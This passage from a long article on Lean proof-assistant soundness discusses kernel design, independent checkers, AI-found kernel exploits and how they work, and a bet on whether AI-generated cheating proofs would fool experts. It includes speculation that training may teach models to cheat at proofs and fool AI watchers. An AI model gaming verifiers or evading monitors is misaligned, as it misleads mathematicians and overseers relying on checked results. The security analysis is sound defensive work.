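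The same method rules out dangerous definitions without a special check. The type `Bad`, whose members contain functions from `Bad` to False, corresponds to an operation that isn't monotone, because a function into False can exist only when its input type is empty. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the construction fails. Lean's kernel instead rejects `Bad` with a positivity check, which has to be implemented correctly.

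Kumar's exploit would not have worked in HOL Light, whose kernel is about 500 lines long, has no code for nested types, and cannot build an expression that applies a function to an argument of the wrong type. Lean's logic needs much more machinery than HOL Light's, though Lean's developers also think of their kernel as small. In slides from June, Lean (2026) listed a "small trusted kernel" among the system's strengths, and Bailey's guide, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct and check terms of Lean's logic.

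Paulson admits that deriving everything is miserable work. In the 1980s he built a way to define recursive functions inside Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of Lean's logic. He later decided that he had misunderstood what his colleagues expected, which was for him to add a new rule for recursion. He concedes that this would have been simple and elegant. He isn't sure why type theories like Lean's can't derive such things from a more basic system, but guesses that the reason is technical.

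A large part of the reason is computation. Types in Lean can contain values. For example, `Vector Nat 4` is the type of lists of exactly four natural numbers. Joining two lists of length 2 gives a list of type `Vector Nat (2 + 2)`, and the kernel has to calculate 2 + 2 to check that this is the same type as `Vector Nat 4`. Lean's kernel therefore has to run functions to check types, and it runs functions on inductive types using their recursors. Types in HOL can't contain numbers, so the HOL Light kernel doesn't have to do this.

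Computation also makes some proofs much shorter. Starting from 27, the Collatz sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lean's kernel can confirm this by applying the rule 111 times and checking the result. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel would produce a chain of small inferences for each step, and the kernel would carry them out one by one, which is slower but at least as trustworthy.

Lean users have wondered how much of this the kernel needs. Johnson (2022), in *Inductive constructions*, reported rebuilding all the inductive types in one of Lean's core files from just three: False, the natural numbers, and pairs in which the type of the second component can depend on the first. Johnson then asked why the kernel handled inductive types at all. Another user, Chris B, replied that the kernel's code implements general rules for checking such types and constructing their recursors. That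 doesn't rule out a smaller kernel with three types built in, but a rebuilt type may not compute as the original does. If an equation such as 2 + 2 = 4 becomes a theorem that the user has to cite, the kernel will no longer automatically treat `Vector Nat (2 + 2)` and `Vector Nat 4` as the same type, and ordinary proofs will need many conversions.

Paulson's case is stronger for nested types than for inductive types in general. Lean 3's kernel, which had no reported soundness bugs, did not include nested types, and moving them into Lean 4's kernel introduced the code that contained Kumar's bug. Breitner has been working on a compromise in which Lean keeps its built-in types but a separate tool translates them into simpler ones afterward. A verified checker for a simpler logic could then confirm the translation.

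De Moura has not conceded the argument, but some of the work he described in October is consistent with Paulson's position. According to de Moura, Arthur Adjedj, who raised the related case during the July repair, is renovating the official kernel and designing simpler ones, partly to make their rules easier to validate.

The other answer is to keep a complicated kernel and prove that it works. Con-leche, the checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent, does this without losing speed. De Moura reports that it executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. This is a serious reply to Paulson's worry that nobody can be sure of a large kernel. It is partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Candle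 avoids relying on Lean because its proof was checked in HOL4.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Paulson also objects to the way Lean stores proofs. In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner designed ML, a programming language for building proof assistants. ML lets a program define a type called "theorem" whose members only the kernel's functions can create. Even if the rest of the program has bugs, it can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel to apply a rule of logic. Once the kernel has applied the rule, nobody needs a record of the steps. Isabelle and the HOL systems follow this design.

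Lean keeps a record of each proof as a proof term. Supporters value this because a separate program can recheck the term, but Paulson wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got through a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He also thinks that keeping proof terms causes soundness errors, because the systems that keep them are the ones that seem to need so much in their kernels.

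Two days later, de Moura argued that independent checking "still works", since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He added that users need current versions of both. He also defended proof terms because they let the kernel receive a proof as plain data and check it in its own process, separate from the code that produced it. By contrast, checking a stranger's proof in an ML-based system usually means running the stranger's program and relying on ML to keep that program away from the kernel.

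The audit by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI was the first real test of Paulson's point. In the days after Kumar's posting, Selsam's cybersecurity AI searched the official kernel for mistakes, and Lean's developers fixed the ones it found in six separate changes. Nanoda caught all of those mistakes, so within a week of the double failure there were several cases in which the official kernel was wrong and nanoda was right.

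In August, an OpenAI agent built two more proofs of False, both exploiting the official kernel's record of earlier comparisons. Comparing expressions is slow, so the kernel recorded those it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B, and B equal to C, it put all three in one group. This would have been harmless if A always equalled C in such cases, but Lean's equality test doesn't guarantee that. The agent constructed three functions for which the kernel finds A equal to B and B equal to C, but finds A and C unequal when it compares them directly.

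The kernel checked the record only if the two expressions had the same hash. An attacker could therefore pad the surrounding expressions to control when the kernel treated A and C as equal and when it didn't, and this inconsistency made the kernel easy to exploit.

In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the kernel classifies a constructor's argument inconsistently while generating the recursor for a data type. One pass counts the argument as a member of the type being defined, so the recursor includes a place for an induction hypothesis, but another pass does not, so the rule for computing with the recursor omits the hypothesis. The recursor then takes a function of four arguments, but its rule supplies only three. The exploit uses this mismatch to create a proposition with two distinguishable proofs, which is a contradiction because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal.

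Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* makes the kernel treat a structure as a proposition in one place and as ordinary data in another. Where the kernel treats the structure as data, the exploit can read a field that is either true or false from each member. But the kernel also treats all members of a proposition as equal, so two members with different fields make true equal to false.

Versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted both exploits, even though 4.33.0 already had the fix for Kumar's bug. Nanoda rejects each in about 12 milliseconds. In the Arena's results, 12 of 18 programs reject the exploit with the faulty recursor and 14 reject the one with the projection. Two smaller kernels, rpylean and nyaya, also accept the faulty recursor.

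Nanoda's record since July is good but not perfect:

| Fault in the official kernel | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| Kumar's unchecked argument | Not in the week-old version |
| The mistakes from Selsam's audit, fixed in six changes | Yes, all of them |
| The faulty record of comparisons, with two exploits | Yes, both exploits |
| Selsam's August bug in extracting data from proofs | No |

Paulson's claim may still be true as he worded it. In the audit, an AI found the bugs by studying the kernel, and nanoda then rejected the resulting false proofs. Nobody seems to have discovered a kernel bug because nanoda unexpectedly rejected a proof that Lean had accepted. But that is a poor measure of a second checker's value, because someone who had received one of those false proofs and run it through nanoda would have seen it rejected.

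The evidence is weaker when an attacker tests a proof on both programs before sending it. Selsam's audit targeted the official kernel, so it isn't surprising that nanoda lacked the same mistakes. Kumar's proof is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do, and both programs accepted it. This is a good argument for running several checkers, since an attacker would have to fool each one.

Keeping them all current creates a smaller risk. If a service installs each new version of nanoda within a day, an attacker could compromise its second check by getting a malicious change into nanoda's code, without finding any bug in the logic. Updating quickly still seems better than relying on an old copy with a published flaw.

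Later developments support Paulson's complaint about the burden of proof terms. De Moura acknowledged in October that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, another Lean repository has more than 50 million, and there are proposals for libraries of over a billion. Lean's developers want to replace the current export files with a more compact binary format and let external checkers recheck only the parts of a project that have changed. Until that works, the proofs that are hardest for people to read will also be among those that take the most computation to recheck.

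### Should Lean restrict metaprograms?

Some people in the online discussion wanted Lean to remove or restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could write Kumar's attack. The proposal has some merit, because Kumar needed a metaprogram to build his malformed declaration, and de Moura says the mistakes found during Selsam's audit could also be reached only that way. A version of Lean that accepted only ordinary declarations would have closed the usual route to all of them.

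De Moura calls the idea of restricting metaprograms "misguided", because the kernel has to reject a bad declaration wherever it came from. The Arena tests support his view, since they contain no metaprograms and vulnerable kernels still accept them. Restricting metaprograms would protect people who compile a stranger's source code, but not a service that receives exported proofs.

A rule strict enough to stop a clever attacker would probably also break many legitimate tactics and much of the notation that mathematicians define for their own fields.

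The developers have focused on separating the kernel from untrusted code. The new `lake check` command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, using a version of the official kernel that runs without the rest of Lean. Users can turn off the sandbox with the `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option. With `--paranoid`, the command also runs a copy of the kernel that stops with an error if something corrupts its memory, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer without any warning. Separating the kernel protects against attacks like Hulin's, where hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel. It wouldn't have stopped Kumar's declaration, which required a fix to the kernel's own checks.

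De Moura's argument doesn't rule out a tool that flags suspicious code without banning it. Thomas, the Lean metaprogrammer in the LessWrong wager, points out that code that tampers with elaboration usually has to call a few distinctive functions, and that reviewers can often find them with a text search. Flagging those calls would miss some attacks and raise false alarms over legitimate tactics, but it would show reviewers where to look first.

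Thomas also considers metaprogramming one of the best defences. Writing Kumar's declaration out as ordinary source code exposes it, and a metaprogram can run that test on every declaration in a project. Without metaprograms, reviewers would lose such tools, while an attacker could still submit exported data.

### A bet on human reviewers

Max and Thomas both expect AI systems to cheat at Lean proofs, and Thomas expects more soundness bugs. They disagree about whether experts would be fooled for long, and they have bet $256 on it, with the money going to the winner's choice of charity. Max wins if all of this happens within a year of their announcement:

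- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discussing it on Lean's Zulip chat.
- It takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a weakness in Lean.

Max's main reason is that he thinks training on Lean will teach models to cheat. If a company also uses another AI to watch for cheating, training may favour models that fool both Lean and the watcher. Max thinks a model with that much practice could get past a quick review by human experts. He also says his background in cybersecurity taught him that nobody can guarantee a system is secure.

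Thomas's main reason is that an exploit has to look normal under every kind of inspection. Even if the kernel accepts it, experts can study the source code, watch how Lean processes it, and examine the exported terms in a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the attacker's code. A trick that works against one of these checks tends to fail against another. He also trusts the Lean community because many of its members know where to look.

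The Collatz disproof would have met some of the conditions. People discussed it on Zulip, an AI at least helped produce it, and by Lean's account the bug worked even through Comparator. At least about 48 hours also passed between Kumar's posting and Gopinathan's report.

It probably would not have counted, though. The bet is about how long it takes to discover that a proof is flawed, which can happen well before anyone works out why. Max had good reason to claim the Collatz proof as a precedent for his side, but he instead said that reviewers could tell it was a cheat and contrasted it with the kind of proof he expects within the year. There is no way to tell when the first experienced Lean user saw through it. If that took until Monday, the case came closer to counting than Max suggests.

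Kumar's proof was about as suspicious as a Lean proof can get, since it suddenly disproved a famous conjecture and used a strange metaprogram. A believable theorem with a proof millions of lines long would be a harder test, and Thomas himself worries about an exploit inside a very large package. Max would also win the bet if the theorem's statement were subtly wrong, and Thomas admits that he gives little attention to mistakes in the trusted statement. That may be Max's easier path, since it doesn't require a bug in Lean.

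### How mathematicians read the bug by autumn

Thomas Hales discussed the reliability of Lean in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog on 9 October. He wrote that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. He began with the logic, recalling that in 1901 Russell found a contradiction in the idea of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Type theory avoids this contradiction by making such a set a syntax error, and Werner's translations between type theory and set theory give mathematicians further reason to trust Lean's foundations.

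That reassurance survives the July bug, which was a programming error, but it would not have protected anyone from Kumar's proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, addressed the bug directly on 12 November, prompted by OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers the month before, many of them with Lean code. He wrote that Lean code does not make a paper certainly correct, but that a Lean check is still far from meaningless despite the soundness bug and the tendency of AIs to cheat. He said readers of AI-generated code need to ask four questions before they believe it.

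Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applies the four questions to its own work in a later article, *The Footprint Moved*. The questions are whether the Lean statement matches the author's claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

Kumar's disproof would have passed the first three tests on Buzzard's list, and the fourth if checked with a week-old version of nanoda. The list is still good, but its last question should include de Moura's advice about current versions.

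Much of Buzzard's concern was with the theorem statements. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

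Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand the Lean statement, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

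That argument is sensible if the kernel is sound. A wrong definition would probably make the classification false, and a false theorem can't be proved in a sound system. But a kernel with a bug like Kumar's can accept a proof of the wrong statement as easily as a proof of the right one. So for very large results, a soundness bug can undermine confidence in the statement as well as in the kernel.

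Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

Artificial Wasteland's results suggest that kernel bugs are not the main problem for ordinary, honest work. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. In the others, eight theorems had gained `Classical.choice` as an axiom, at least partly because Lean had changed how it proves a basic fact about numbers. Thirteen of the site's statements went beyond what its files proved.
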